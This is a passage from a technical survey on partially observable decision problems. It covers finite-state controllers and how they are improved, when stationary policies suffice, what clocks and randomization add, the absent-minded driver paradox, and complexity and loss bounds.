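| Middle, empty | 1.91 | 2.36 |

A cart that starts properly visits only four of these pairs. The others show the effect of being in the wrong node. For example, a loaded cart that drives left from the middle wastes two steps.

The agent cannot see the hidden state, so the designer chooses the starting node by averaging each node's value over the possible hidden states. Suppose the cart starts in the middle and is loaded with probability $b$. Starting in "drive right" has an expected value of $1.91 + b$ and "drive left" has 2.36, so "drive right" is better when $b$ is above about 0.45. Each node's value is a linear function of the belief, and the controller's value at each belief is the highest of these lines.

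### Searching for a better controller

Hansen (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, uses these lines to improve a controller step by step. The method, which Hansen first presented in 1998, is called policy iteration:

1. Compute the value of every pair of node and hidden state.
2. Construct candidate nodes. Each has an action and, for every observation, a successor among the existing nodes. Keep the candidates that would be the best first step for some belief.
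3. Compare the candidates with the existing nodes. If a candidate is at least as good as an old node in every hidden state, it replaces that node. Other new candidates join the controller as additional nodes.
4. Remove old nodes that match no candidate, unless the controller can still reach them from a node that does.

If the controller isn't already optimal, each round of this algorithm makes it at least as good for every belief and better for some. Hansen also proves that after finitely many rounds, the controller's value is within any chosen distance of the best general policy's. The algorithm doesn't get stuck at a local optimum, which is a controller that no small change improves even though a very different controller would be better. It may never reach an exact optimum, because some POMDPs have no optimal finite-state controller.

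Policy iteration can produce very large controllers. *Bounded Finite State Controllers* (Poupart and Boutilier, 2003) points out that one round can add as many as $|A| \cdot |N|^{|O|}$ nodes, which is 200,000 with two actions, ten nodes and five observations. Hansen tested the method on nine problems with an average of about nine hidden states. Five had small optimal controllers, and policy iteration found them quickly. In one of these, a part-painting task, it took 31 seconds to reduce the error to 0.1, while value iteration, the standard method at the time, took 1,776 seconds. On the other four problems, the controller grew to hundreds of nodes without reaching an optimum. Hansen concludes that the difficulty of a POMDP depends mainly on the size of the controller it needs, and less on its number of states.

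One can instead fix the number of nodes in advance, but finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is NP-hard. Meuleau and colleagues prove this by treating the pairs of node and hidden state as the states of a new POMDP in which the agent observes only its node. The best controller is then the best memoryless policy for the new POMDP, and finding such a policy was already known to be NP-hard.

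The first of two search methods, branch and bound, fills in the controller's rules one at a time. For each partial controller, it computes an upper bound, which is the value an agent could get if it saw the hidden state as well as the node. It discards the partial controller if another controller is guaranteed to do better than this bound. This method finds the best deterministic controller of the given size, but the search time rises steeply with the number of nodes.

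The second, gradient ascent, starts with random choices and adjusts their probabilities in whichever direction raises the value. Sinha and Mahajan give the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{s,n,a} d(s,n,a)\, Q(s,n,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid n),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters, $d$ is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in hidden state $s$ and node $n$, and $Q$ is the value of doing so. This version holds the node-update rule fixed and requires a model of the environment. Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments*, do without the model. Their agent runs many trials and raises the probabilities of the actions and node changes that preceded reward. It can therefore work on problems with too many hidden states to list.

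Gradient ascent can stop at a local optimum. Poupart and Boutilier give the example of a system that asks users about their preferences, where each question carries a penalty and no single answer is worth much. Suppose there are two questions, each with a penalty of 1, and the answers are worth 10 together but nothing separately. If the system asks the first with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, its expected reward is $10pq - p - q$. Always asking both gives 8. But if $p$ and $q$ both start below 0.1, lowering either one raises the expected reward, so gradient ascent ends with a system that asks nothing and gets 0.

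Poupart and Boutilier combine the two approaches in bounded policy iteration. The algorithm keeps the number of nodes fixed and uses linear programming to replace one node at a time with a random mixture of Hansen-style candidates. On its own, this step can get stuck in even more places than gradient ascent. But the linear program also identifies the beliefs at which no improvement is possible. The algorithm looks one step ahead from those beliefs, and if it finds a belief where a new node would help, it adds the node and continues.

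This approach found the optimal policy in the question-asking problem, where gradient ascent had failed. On larger problems the results were mixed. In a pursuit task with 870 states, it matched the result of point-based value iteration, a leading rival, in a third of the time. On three other benchmarks it took far longer than point-based value iteration and did worse, scoring 1.81 against 2.25 in one case. Point-based value iteration plans only for beliefs that can arise from one starting point, which gives it an advantage when there are few of them. *Incremental Policy Iteration with Guaranteed Escape from Local Optima in POMDP Planning*, from 2015, adds a method that provably escapes local optima, again using new nodes.

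### Near-optimal controllers for average reward

Hansen's guarantee relies on discounting. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, prove that finite memory also suffices for near-optimal average reward per step, even though only the distant future affects that average. For every finite POMDP, every initial belief and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some deterministic finite-state controller comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average that any general policy can achieve.

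Their proof starts from a policy with unlimited memory and builds a finite controller out of pieces of it. By an earlier theorem, the agent can, with high probability, get close to a belief from which the following holds: some policy $\sigma$ is optimal, and under $\sigma$ the average reward settles at a level that depends only on the hidden state at that moment. This opening takes a finite number of steps, so a finite controller can store it. The rest goes as follows:

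1. Sort the possible hidden states into groups that lead to the same average under $\sigma$.
2. For each group, keep track of which states the environment could be in now if it had started in that group. There are only finitely many combinations of such sets.
3. For each combination that $\sigma$ can produce, store one history that leads to it.
4. Divide time into long blocks. At the start of each block, look up the stored history for the current combination and act as $\sigma$ would after that history.

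If the blocks are long enough, each earns close to the right average. The controller has to remember only the current combination and what has happened within the block.

Tracking only which states are possible overall, without the groups, isn't enough. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example in which two hidden states alternate at every step and the agent observes nothing. The environment starts in the first state with probability ¼. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first state, and the other gives a reward of 1 in the second. Both states are always possible, so an agent that tracks only the possible states always takes the same action and averages ½. With one bit of memory, the agent can alternate between the actions and average ¾.

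Remembering the last $k$ steps is also not enough, however large $k$ is. In another of their examples, the first signal tells the agent which of two subsystems it has entered. Afterwards both subsystems can produce the same signals for an arbitrarily long time, but they call for different actions. The best value is 5/6, while agents with a sliding window get at most ½. A controller can keep the first signal in its node indefinitely. For agents that observe nothing, a window is enough, and some eventually repeating sequence of actions is nearly optimal.

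The theorem promises a controller without limiting its size, and no computable limit can exist. Suppose a program could take any POMDP and any $\varepsilon$ and compute a number of nodes that was always sufficient. We could then list every deterministic controller up to that size, compute the average reward of each from its Markov chain, and take the highest. That would approximate the best value to within $\varepsilon$, which Madani and colleagues proved no algorithm can do for average reward. So any computable formula for the size, however fast it grows, is too small for some POMDP. (With discounting a computable limit does exist, since the agent can ignore rewards that are far enough away.)

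Suppose we know that the best value is either at least $x + \varepsilon$ or at most $x - \varepsilon$. Searching through larger and larger controllers can still confirm the first case, because the search eventually finds a controller worth more than $x$ and stops. In the second case the search runs forever, and we can't tell at any point that it will.

Average reward is a comparatively easy objective for finite-state controllers. For parity objectives, which concern what happens infinitely often, Chatterjee and colleagues cite POMDPs in which a policy with infinite memory succeeds with probability 1 but every finite-state controller succeeds with probability 0.

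### When has a bounded agent converged?

A learning agent with finite memory is also a finite-state controller. Its nodes include every possible setting of its parameters, and it learns by moving between nodes. There is no obvious point at which it stops moving, so it is unclear what it means for the agent to finish learning. Abel and colleagues propose two definitions.

The first concerns behaviour. The agent's minimal size at time $t$ is the smallest $n$ such that, after any history of at least $t$ steps that can occur, some agent with $n$ states would act exactly as this one does from then on. This number never rises, so it eventually reaches a lowest value, and the agent's behaviour has then converged. Suppose the cart first pushes against the left wall for ten steps and then makes round trips. At the start it needs 11 states, mostly to count the pushes. With one push left, it needs only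 two. An agent that settles on one arm of a slot machine ends with a minimal size of 1, and one that settles on a memoryless policy in an MDP ends with at most one state per observation.

The second definition concerns performance. Let $v(h)$ be the agent's expected future performance after history $h$. The distortion at time $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \sup_{h,\,h'} \big|\, v(h) - v(hh') \,\big|,$$

where $h$ has at least $t$ steps and the agent is in the same internal state after $h$ as after the longer history $hh'$. Distortion can't rise either, and performance has converged when it has reached its limit.

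The limit can be nonzero even for an optimal agent. The two-node cart is in "drive right" both at the left end, where its future is worth 2.62, and in the middle with a load, where it is worth 2.91, so its distortion stays at 0.29. If the cart also stored its position, its state would determine its future value and the distortion would be zero. Distortion therefore measures how well the agent's state predicts its performance, not how good that performance is.

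Abel and colleagues prove that either of the two kinds of convergence can occur first. If we judge the wall-pushing cart by average reward, its distortion is zero from the start because its long-run average is always ¼, but its minimal size is still falling. Conversely, an agent with a single state that always presses the same button has converged in behaviour from the start. If the button gives no reward for 100 steps and a reward of 1 per step afterwards, the agent's discounted performance converges only when the rewards begin.

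Finite memory also affects older convergence theorems. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, provably finds the optimal values in an MDP if its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. A machine with finitely many states can't keep shrinking them forever. Abel and colleagues leave open whether a bounded version can have the same guarantee.

### Memory outside the agent

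All these results count only the memory inside the agent. A Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, consists of a finite controller and an unlimited tape. At each step the controller reads one symbol, writes another and moves along the tape. A finite-state controller can therefore carry out any computation if its environment contains something that works like such a tape.

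This doesn't contradict the Myhill–Nerode argument, because the controller still responds to its observations in a finite-state way, but some of those observations now come from marks it made earlier. With an endless strip of paper and enough time between new bits, the agent with the button can tally the 1s and check whether the total is a square. Someone who watched only the bits and the button would see behaviour that no finite-state controller can produce by itself.

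An agent with a notebook of limited size is still a finite-state controller. For example, a two-node controller that can read and set ten external bits is equivalent to a controller with $2 \times 2^{10} = 2{,}048$ nodes. The agent falls outside the class only if its storage has no fixed limit.

Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, use this idea to classify agents built on large language models. They look at the memory that the surrounding software allows an agent to keep between steps, whatever the model inside it does:

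| Memory that the software enforces | Class | What an analyst can compute |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, finite amount | Regular | The probability of reaching an unsafe state, from a finite model |
| A stack of unlimited depth, with access only to the top | Context-free | Many questions about reachable states, from a model with a stack |
| Unlimited storage that the agent can read and write freely | Turing-complete | No general method; only limited runs or simplified models |

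A flight-booking agent that fills in a destination, a date and a budget from fixed lists belongs to the first class. If it can interrupt one task to start another, with interruptions nested to any depth, and return to each task afterwards, it needs the second. An agent that keeps adding to its own files and can reread them at any time belongs to the third. Koohestani and colleagues recommend the weakest class that can do the job, because software can then answer the most questions about the agent automatically.

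The classification also covers groups of agents. A group of regular agents is also regular, although its number of states is the product of its members' state counts. If the agents share a file store with no size limit, the group can simulate a Turing machine, even though each member has finite memory.

The boundaries in the table are less clear in practice. Every deployed agent has finite storage and is therefore technically regular, but it can have far too many states to analyse one by one. A context window of only 1,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has about $10^{4{,}699}$ possible contents. Koohestani and colleagues therefore analyse a simplified model that merges many of the agent's configurations, and they require merged configurations to allow the same next steps. A memory limit can also easily miss some of the agent's storage. If a booking tool accepts free-text notes of any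 length and the agent can look them up later, the notes give it unlimited storage, whatever limit the software places on its official memory.

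## Stationary policies: when they suffice, and what a clock or randomness adds

Stationary policies are the smallest of the three classes, but an agent that can see the whole state often needs nothing more.

### The classical theorem

In a finite MDP with discounted reward and no deadline, some deterministic stationary policy is at least as good as every general policy. In a 2025 seminar talk, Aditya Mahajan traced this theorem to Richard Bellman's dynamic programming (1957) and David Blackwell's 1964 result that an agent loses nothing by choosing its action from the current state alone.

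The proof uses the dynamic programming equation for information states, known as the Bellman equation. In an MDP the current state is itself an information state, so the best value $V^*(s)$ of each state satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

1. The equation has exactly one solution. Take two guesses at the values that differ by at most $d$ in any state, and put each into the right-hand side. The results differ by at most $\gamma d$, so repeating this brings all guesses to the same point. This step needs discounting. It also needs a best action to exist in each state, which holds because there are finitely many actions.
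2. No general policy beats $V^*$. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state is on average at most $V^*(s)$, whatever happened earlier. This step needs full observation and the Markov property, since otherwise the history could help to predict the next state. Applying the inequality $T$ times shows that the expected discounted reward from the first $T$ steps is at most $V^*(s_1) - \gamma^T\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{T+1})]$. The last term vanishes as $T$ grows, again because of discounting.
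3. A stationary policy attains $V^*$. Choose one maximising action for each state, and every inequality in step 2 becomes an equality. Without a deadline the same equation holds at every step, so the same choices stay right forever.

The second step also assumes that the agent maximises an expected sum of rewards, without side constraints. The agent can then ignore the rewards it has already collected and choose its action in each state separately.

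The cart with a load sensor, for example, has 16 deterministic stationary policies. The one that makes round trips is as good as any general policy, whichever of the four states the cart starts in.

### Deadlines, constraints and attitudes to risk

The theorem can fail even for an agent that sees everything. Suppose the cart has its load sensor, each move costs 0.2 in fuel, waiting is free, and work stops after eight steps with no discounting. From the right end, another delivery costs 0.8 and earns 1, so it is worthwhile if at least four steps remain. The best plan is to deliver twice and wait for the last two steps, which earns $2 - 6 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. A cart with a stationary policy must do the same thing every time it is at the right end. It ends with 0.4 if it always drives back, because it wastes fuel on a third delivery it can't finish, and with 0.6 if it always stops there.

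Dynamic programming still works with a deadline, but it needs a separate value for each combination of state and remaining steps. The resulting policy uses only the current state and a clock.

Constraints cause a different failure. A limit on fuel links choices that the Bellman equation treats separately, so coin flips can be worthwhile even for an agent with perfect memory. Suppose a machine earns 1 and burns one unit of fuel on each step it runs, and may burn at most half a unit per step on average. A stationary policy without coin flips has to leave it off forever and earns nothing. A policy with a clock can run it every second step and earn ½ per step. Flipping a fair coin at each step to decide whether to run it earns the same on average.

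If the limit applies to expected discounted totals, randomized stationary policies are still enough. For any policy, let $d(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A stationary policy that chooses $a$ in $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/\sum_{a'} d(s,a')$ has the same expected discounted counts, so its expected discounted reward and fuel use are also the same.

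An agent may care about risk as well as the average payoff. Liu and Koenig (2005), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, compare a certain \$4.5 million with an even chance of \$10 million or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, but an agent whose utility for a total of $w$ dollars is $-0.9999997^w$ prefers the certain sum, because its expected utility is −0.26 and the gamble's is −0.525.

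For exponential utilities like this one, a deterministic stationary policy is still optimal if there is no discounting and all rewards have the same sign. With discounting, Liu and Koenig note, sometimes every optimal policy is non-stationary, because discounting shrinks the stakes over time and this agent is nearly indifferent to risk when the stakes are small. Suppose the offer arrives after an unpredictable delay and $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent should take the certain sum if the delay is at most 19 steps and gamble if it is longer. At 20 steps, the prizes are worth only about \$0.55 million and \$1.2 million. The state is the same whether the delay was short or long, so the agent needs a clock to choose correctly.

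With other attitudes to risk, the agent needs to know how much it has already earned. Suppose it only wants to maximize its chance of earning at least 2 in total, and must choose between a certain 1 and an even chance of 2 or nothing. It should take the certain 1 if it already has 1, and gamble if it has nothing. No stationary rule can do both unless the state includes the running total. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) notes more generally that an optimal stationary policy may not exist for an arbitrary measure of risk.

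### Four classes under hidden state

Hidden state breaks the second step of the proof, because the history can now help to predict what comes next. Sinha and Mahajan study an agent that keeps some fixed agent state, such as its latest observation, and ask what it gains from a clock and from coin flips. Allowing or forbidding each gives four classes:

| | No coin flips | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
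| No clock | One rule from agent state to action | One rule from agent state to action probabilities |
| Clock | A separate rule for each step | A separate rule for each step, with action probabilities |

Their best values satisfy

$$J_{\text{neither}} \;\le\; J_{\text{coins}} \;\le\; J_{\text{clock and coins}} = J_{\text{clock}} \;\le\; J_{\text{general}}.$$

The inequalities hold because each class contains the one before it, while the equality needs a proof. If the agent state is an information state, all five values are equal. Otherwise each inequality can be strict.

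### What a clock can add

Sinha and Mahajan illustrate the value of a clock with an infinite line of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent starts in state 1 and observes only whether its current state is odd or even. Action 0 is right in states 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with each gap one longer than the last, and action 1 is right in all other states. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward one state, while the wrong action gives a reward of −1 and returns it to state 1.

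Nothing here is random, so an agent that remembers its past always knows its state. It earns 1 at every step, for a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that uses only its latest observation has four policies without coin flips:

- Two of them take action 1 in odd states. The first move is then wrong, and the agent stays in state 1 forever, for a value of −10.
- Taking action 0 everywhere leads through states 1, 2 and 3 and back to 1, with rewards of 1, 1 and −1. The value is $(1+\gamma-\gamma^2)/(1-\gamma^3) = 1.09/0.271$, or about 4.02.
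- Taking action 0 in odd states and action 1 in even ones earns 1 and −1 in turn. The value is $1/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.53.

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, also searched the randomized policies, varying the probabilities in steps of 0.01 and simulating each policy. The best was hardly better than 4.02. With a clock, the agent can take the right action for state $t$ at step $t$ and earn the full 10.

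This clock has to count forever. The correct actions never settle into a repeating pattern, so no finite-state controller earns exactly 10. A clock that counts to $L$ and starts again needs only $L$ memory states, and Sinha and colleagues computed the best value for each period up to 10:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

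A longer period is guaranteed to be at least as good as a shorter one only if it is a multiple of the shorter one. Doubling a period of 1, 3 or 5 gains nothing here, probably because the agent can already see whether its state is odd or even.

A clock can also replace memory in a less obvious way. In another of their examples, an agent learns at the start of a corridor of $2n$ identical-looking cells whether its goal lies up or down at the far end. An agent that remembers only its last $2n$ observations and actions has forgotten the direction by the time it has to turn, so it does no better than chance.

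Yet an agent that sees only its current cell's appearance can succeed with a clock that separates odd from even steps. If the goal is up, the agent sets off at once; if the goal is down, it waits one step first. It then reaches the turn on an odd step in one case and an even step in the other, so it can use the clock to choose which way to go.

The trick works only if the agent can control when it arrives. Suppose a lamp shows red or green at random, and the agent must name that colour at the next step. An agent with only a clock and its current observation is right half the time, while one bit of memory makes it right every time.

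### What coin flips can add

For the value of coin flips, Sinha and Mahajan use three hidden states and an agent that observes nothing. Action 0 earns −1, 0 or 2 depending on the state, and action 1 always costs 0.5. A stationary policy is then a single number $p$, the probability of action 1, and its value is

$$J(p) = \big[(I - \gamma P_p)^{-1} r_p\big]_0,$$

where $P_p$ and $r_p$ are the transition probabilities and rewards averaged over the two actions, and the subscript marks the starting state. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the best choice is $p \approx 0.39$, so both policies without coin flips are worse. Always taking action 1, for instance, is worth −5.

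*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* gives a more extreme example with three states, two of which look the same. To reach the third state, the agent must take one action in the first state and the other action in the second. A deterministic memoryless policy takes the same action in both, so it reaches the third state with probability 0. A memoryless policy that chooses uniformly at random reaches it with probability 1. With a clock, the agent can take the two actions in the right order and arrive in two steps.

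The table compares the examples so far:

| Problem | Neither | Coin flips | Clock | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart without a load sensor (value) | 0.90 | 1.46 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Endless line (value) | 4.02 | about 4.02 | 10 | 10 |
| Two states that look the same (chance of reaching the goal) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Naming the lamp's colour (chance of being right) | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |

### Why a clock removes the need for coin flips

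Sinha and Mahajan prove the equality in the ordering through what they call the designer's approach. Imagine a designer who chooses the agent's rule for each step in advance. The designer observes nothing while the agent runs, but can calculate the joint probability of every hidden state $s$ and agent state $z$ at each step:

$$\xi_t(s,z) = \mathbb{P}(S_t = s,\, Z_t = z).$$

The current $\xi_t$ and the rule $\pi_t$ for this step determine both the expected reward and the next distribution $\xi_{t+1}$. The designer therefore faces a fully observed problem with no randomness, in which $\xi$ is the state and choosing a rule is the action. Its Bellman equation is

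$$V(\xi) = \max_{\pi} \big[\, r(\xi,\pi) + \gamma\, V(\phi(\xi,\pi)) \,\big],$$

where $r(\xi,\pi)$ is the expected reward and $\phi(\xi,\pi)$ is the next distribution. Solving it gives the best clock-aware policy for that agent state. With a load that falls off at random, for example, the designer of a memoryless cart would work out the chance of a load at each position and step, and then choose the moves for that step.

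Suppose the designer lets the agent flip a fair coin between rules A and B at some step. The next distribution is halfway between those that follow A and B. The designer can't see how the coin lands, so one later plan has to serve both cases. Its value is the average of what it earns after A and after B, and neither amount can exceed what the best plan for that case alone would earn. The coin flip is therefore worth at most the average of choosing A and choosing B outright, so one of the two rules is at least as good as the flip.

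$V$ is convex, and $r$ and $\phi$ are linear in the rule's probabilities. A convex function on the set of possible rules reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners are the deterministic rules.

The argument fails without a clock because the designer must then use the same rule at every step. A coin flip added at one step is therefore added at every step, and the value is no longer convex in the probabilities.

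This approach is hard to use in practice because there are infinitely many distributions $\xi$, and calculating them requires a model of the environment. The optimal policy may also need a new rule at every step, and no learning program can store infinitely many rules. Sinha and colleagues therefore learn policies whose rules repeat after a fixed number of steps.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a driver who plans his trip home before setting out. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one. This is a POMDP with two hidden states and one observation, and his possible plans are the stationary policies.

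Without coin flips, he can always exit and get 0, or always continue and get 1. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, he expects

$$p^2 \times 1 + p(1-p) \times 4 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives the driver an expected payoff of 1.25. The best probability of continuing is $p = 2/3$, which gives 4/3. With a clock or a second node, he could continue at the first exit and leave at the second, and would get 4.

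Piccione and Rubinstein call a decision problem absent-minded if the same situation can arise twice in one run and the agent can't tell the two apart. They reprove Isbell's 1957 result that, without absent-mindedness, every plan with coin flips has a plan without them that is at least as good. In every absent-minded problem, coin flips help for some payoffs.

An agent with a clock is never absent-minded, because each time step occurs only once. For problems with a deadline, Sinha and Mahajan's equality therefore already follows from Isbell's result. They believe their version for discounted POMDPs is new.

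### Should the driver change the plan on the road?

Suppose the driver has no coin and plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now is worth $½ \times 0 + ½ \times 4 = 2$, more than the 1 he expects from his plan. He now wants to abandon the best plan he had, even though his preferences haven't changed and he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach an exit.

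The conflict remains when he can flip coins. With $p = 2/3$, a hundred trips bring him to the first exit 100 times and to the second about 67 times. At an exit, he therefore believes with probability $\alpha = 0.6$ that it is the first. If he can choose a new $p$ for this exit and any later one, he expects

$$\alpha\,(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)\,\big(p + 4(1-p)\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, this expected payoff is highest at $p = 1/3$, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to the plan. But a driver who used $p = 1/3$ for the whole trip would average only 1. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the driver's original plan survives reconsideration only if he is certain that he is at the first exit, a belief they consider unreasonable.

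Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the planning stage and the action stage do differ, but that there is no inconsistency. A driver at one exit controls only what he does there and should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. With the plan of $p = 2/3$, the calculation is:

| Choice at this exit | If it is the first (0.6) | If it is the second (0.4) | Expected payoff |
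|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

The two choices are equally good, so he has no reason to change his plan. No other value of $p$ makes them equal, and he would have a reason to change any plan without coin flips.

The value of 1.6 is odd because the same plan was worth 4/3 in the bar. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that the driver, once at an exit, would refuse an offer of 4/3 to stop, although he would have thought it fair before leaving the bar. The difference arises because trips that reach both exits count twice when we average over exits, and those trips never end in the disastrous area.

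In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein answer several such replies. Most of them lead to the original plan, but each rests on a different assumption about what the driver can control. Barton Lipman describes an approach in which the driver assumes that whatever he chooses now he will also choose later. Under that assumption, the only plan he would keep on reconsideration is to exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when evaluated at the bar.

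Piccione and Rubinstein find the assumption of Aumann and colleagues plausible but see no reason to require it. They ask why a driver who changes his action at one exit should not expect to make the same change at another that looks exactly the same. They also object that a coin is not always available, and that the paradox is strongest without one.

The two sides agree on which stationary policy is best at the start of the trip, so an engineer who fixes a controller in advance can ignore the dispute. It matters for an agent that reconsiders its plan while it runs. For such an agent, the rule of Aumann and colleagues has a clear advantage because the best plan always passes their test. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the plan passes because the gain from changing one action once equals the slope of the plan's value in that direction,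 and at the best plan no available direction slopes upwards.

A plan can pass the test without being the best one. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B twice and can't tell the two occasions apart. It earns 3 for choosing A both times, 2 for choosing B both times and 0 otherwise. If it plans to choose B both times, switching to A on just one occasion would lower its payoff from 2 to 0, so it keeps its plan even though choosing A both times would earn 3.

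If a plan passes the test, later work calls it a causal decision theory equilibrium, because the agent counts only the effects of its present action. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that such an equilibrium always exists. Under evidential decision theory, the agent also treats its present choice as evidence about its choices in identical situations. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs each theory with its own rule for forming beliefs and proves that the same plans pass under both pairings when there is no absent-mindedness.

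### Why dynamic programming does not apply directly

Dynamic programming needs a value for each situation that the agent can tell apart. For the memoryless cart, "middle" has no such value. It covers two hidden states, and how often the cart is in each depends on the moves it makes elsewhere. The standard calculation also replaces all future reward with the value of the next agent state:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{future} \mid z_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\text{future} \mid z_{t+1}] \,\big|\, z_t, a_t\big].$$

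As Mahajan points out, this step assumes that the agent still has at time $t+1$ the information it had at time $t$. If the agent has forgotten some of that information, the two sides can differ.

Sinha and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges, under standard conditions, when an agent treats its agent state as the full state. But it converges to the values of an imaginary MDP that depends on how the agent behaved while learning.

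If the cart without a load sensor explores by moving left and right with equal probability, it has a load on half of its visits to the middle, so the program learns that moving right from the middle earns ½ on average. In the imaginary MDP, the cart can earn this ½ every second step by going back and forth between the middle and the right end, without ever fetching a new load. The program estimates the value of this plan from the start at 2.37, but its real value is 0.90. If the cart had moved right 80% of the time while exploring, the estimate would have been 0.95. The program would have chosen the same policy in both cases, although stationary policies with coin flips can earn 1.46.

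### How hard it is to find the best memoryless policy

Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. In 2012, Nikos Vlassis, Littman and David Barber proved that finding the best randomized memoryless policy is also NP-hard, even when the agent observes nothing and only has to choose one set of action probabilities.

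An environment built from a logical formula shows where the difficulty comes from. Each clause of the formula, such as "x or not-y or z", contains three different variables. The environment picks a clause at random and shows the agent its variables one at a time. The agent answers "true" or "false" to each, and earns 1 at the end if at least one answer makes the clause true. A memoryless agent sees only the name of the current variable, so it must give that variable the same answer in every clause. Its policy is therefore an assignment of truth values, and its value is the share of clauses that the assignment satisfies.

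Finding a policy with value 1 therefore means finding an assignment that satisfies the whole formula, an NP-hard problem. Randomizing doesn't help, because no variable appears twice in one run, so the agent isn't absent-minded.

Even an approximate answer is hard to compute. Random answers satisfy seven-eighths of the clauses on average, and Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be fully satisfied from those where no assignment does much better than seven-eighths. Tewolde and colleagues cite a matching result for decision problems with forgetting in general. For any $\varepsilon$ below 1/8, it is NP-complete to decide whether some policy achieves a value of $v$ or every policy achieves at most $v - \varepsilon$.

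In a decision problem with finitely many possible runs, the value of a policy that flips coins is a polynomial in its action probabilities, such as $4p - 3p^2$ for the driver. Finding the best such policy therefore means maximising a polynomial. Tewolde and colleagues note that, conversely, maximising any polynomial whose variables lie between 0 and 1 is equivalent to some decision problem with forgetting. A general method for finding the best memoryless policy would thus also have to be able to maximise any such polynomial.

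Researchers usually settle for a policy that no small change improves. Tewolde and colleagues compared methods on 61 problems, some modelled on tests of AI agents in simulation, where the agent must not be able to tell whether it has been tested before. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, finished only on tiny problems, while gradient ascent handled much larger ones.

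Regret matching, a game-theory method previously used mostly for two-player games, was often orders of magnitude faster than gradient ascent. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have been than the current policy, then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. The policies it found were at least as good as those from gradient ascent, and often better, although it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

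## How much value is lost by moving to a smaller policy class

In the examples so far, the loss from moving to a smaller policy class has ranged from nothing to all of the available reward. A general bound on the loss therefore requires an assumption about the discounting, the environment or the agent's summary of its history.

### Remembering only the first steps

The simplest bound needs only discounting. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and an agent follows the best general policy for $T$ steps and then acts arbitrarily. It can lose only rewards that come after those steps, and discounting limits their value, as it did for shortened planning problems. The loss is at most

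$$\frac{\gamma^{T} R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, a loss of at most 0.1 requires $0.9^T \le 0.01$, which first holds at $T = 44$. A finite-state controller can store 44 observations, so for every finite POMDP with these rewards and this discount factor, some controller comes within 0.1 of the best general policy.

The obvious controller has a node for each sequence of earlier observations. With two possible observations, a Mealy machine of this kind needs $2^{44} - 1$ nodes, or about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$. The cart has three possible observations, so it would need even more by this method, although two nodes are enough for it to lose no value. The bound depends only on the environment's discounting and range of rewards, so it is the same for easy and hard problems with the same discounting and reward range.

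Despite its node count, the controller needs only 44 bits of memory to record 44 observations. Its table of rules is much larger. With two actions, the table takes up about 4.4 terabytes, which would fit on a disk, but someone would have to work out the entries. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same loss requires 688 steps and about $10^{207}$ nodes, and no disk could hold the table. A proof that a good finite-state controller exists may therefore not apply to any agent that someone could build.

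### Summaries that lose a little

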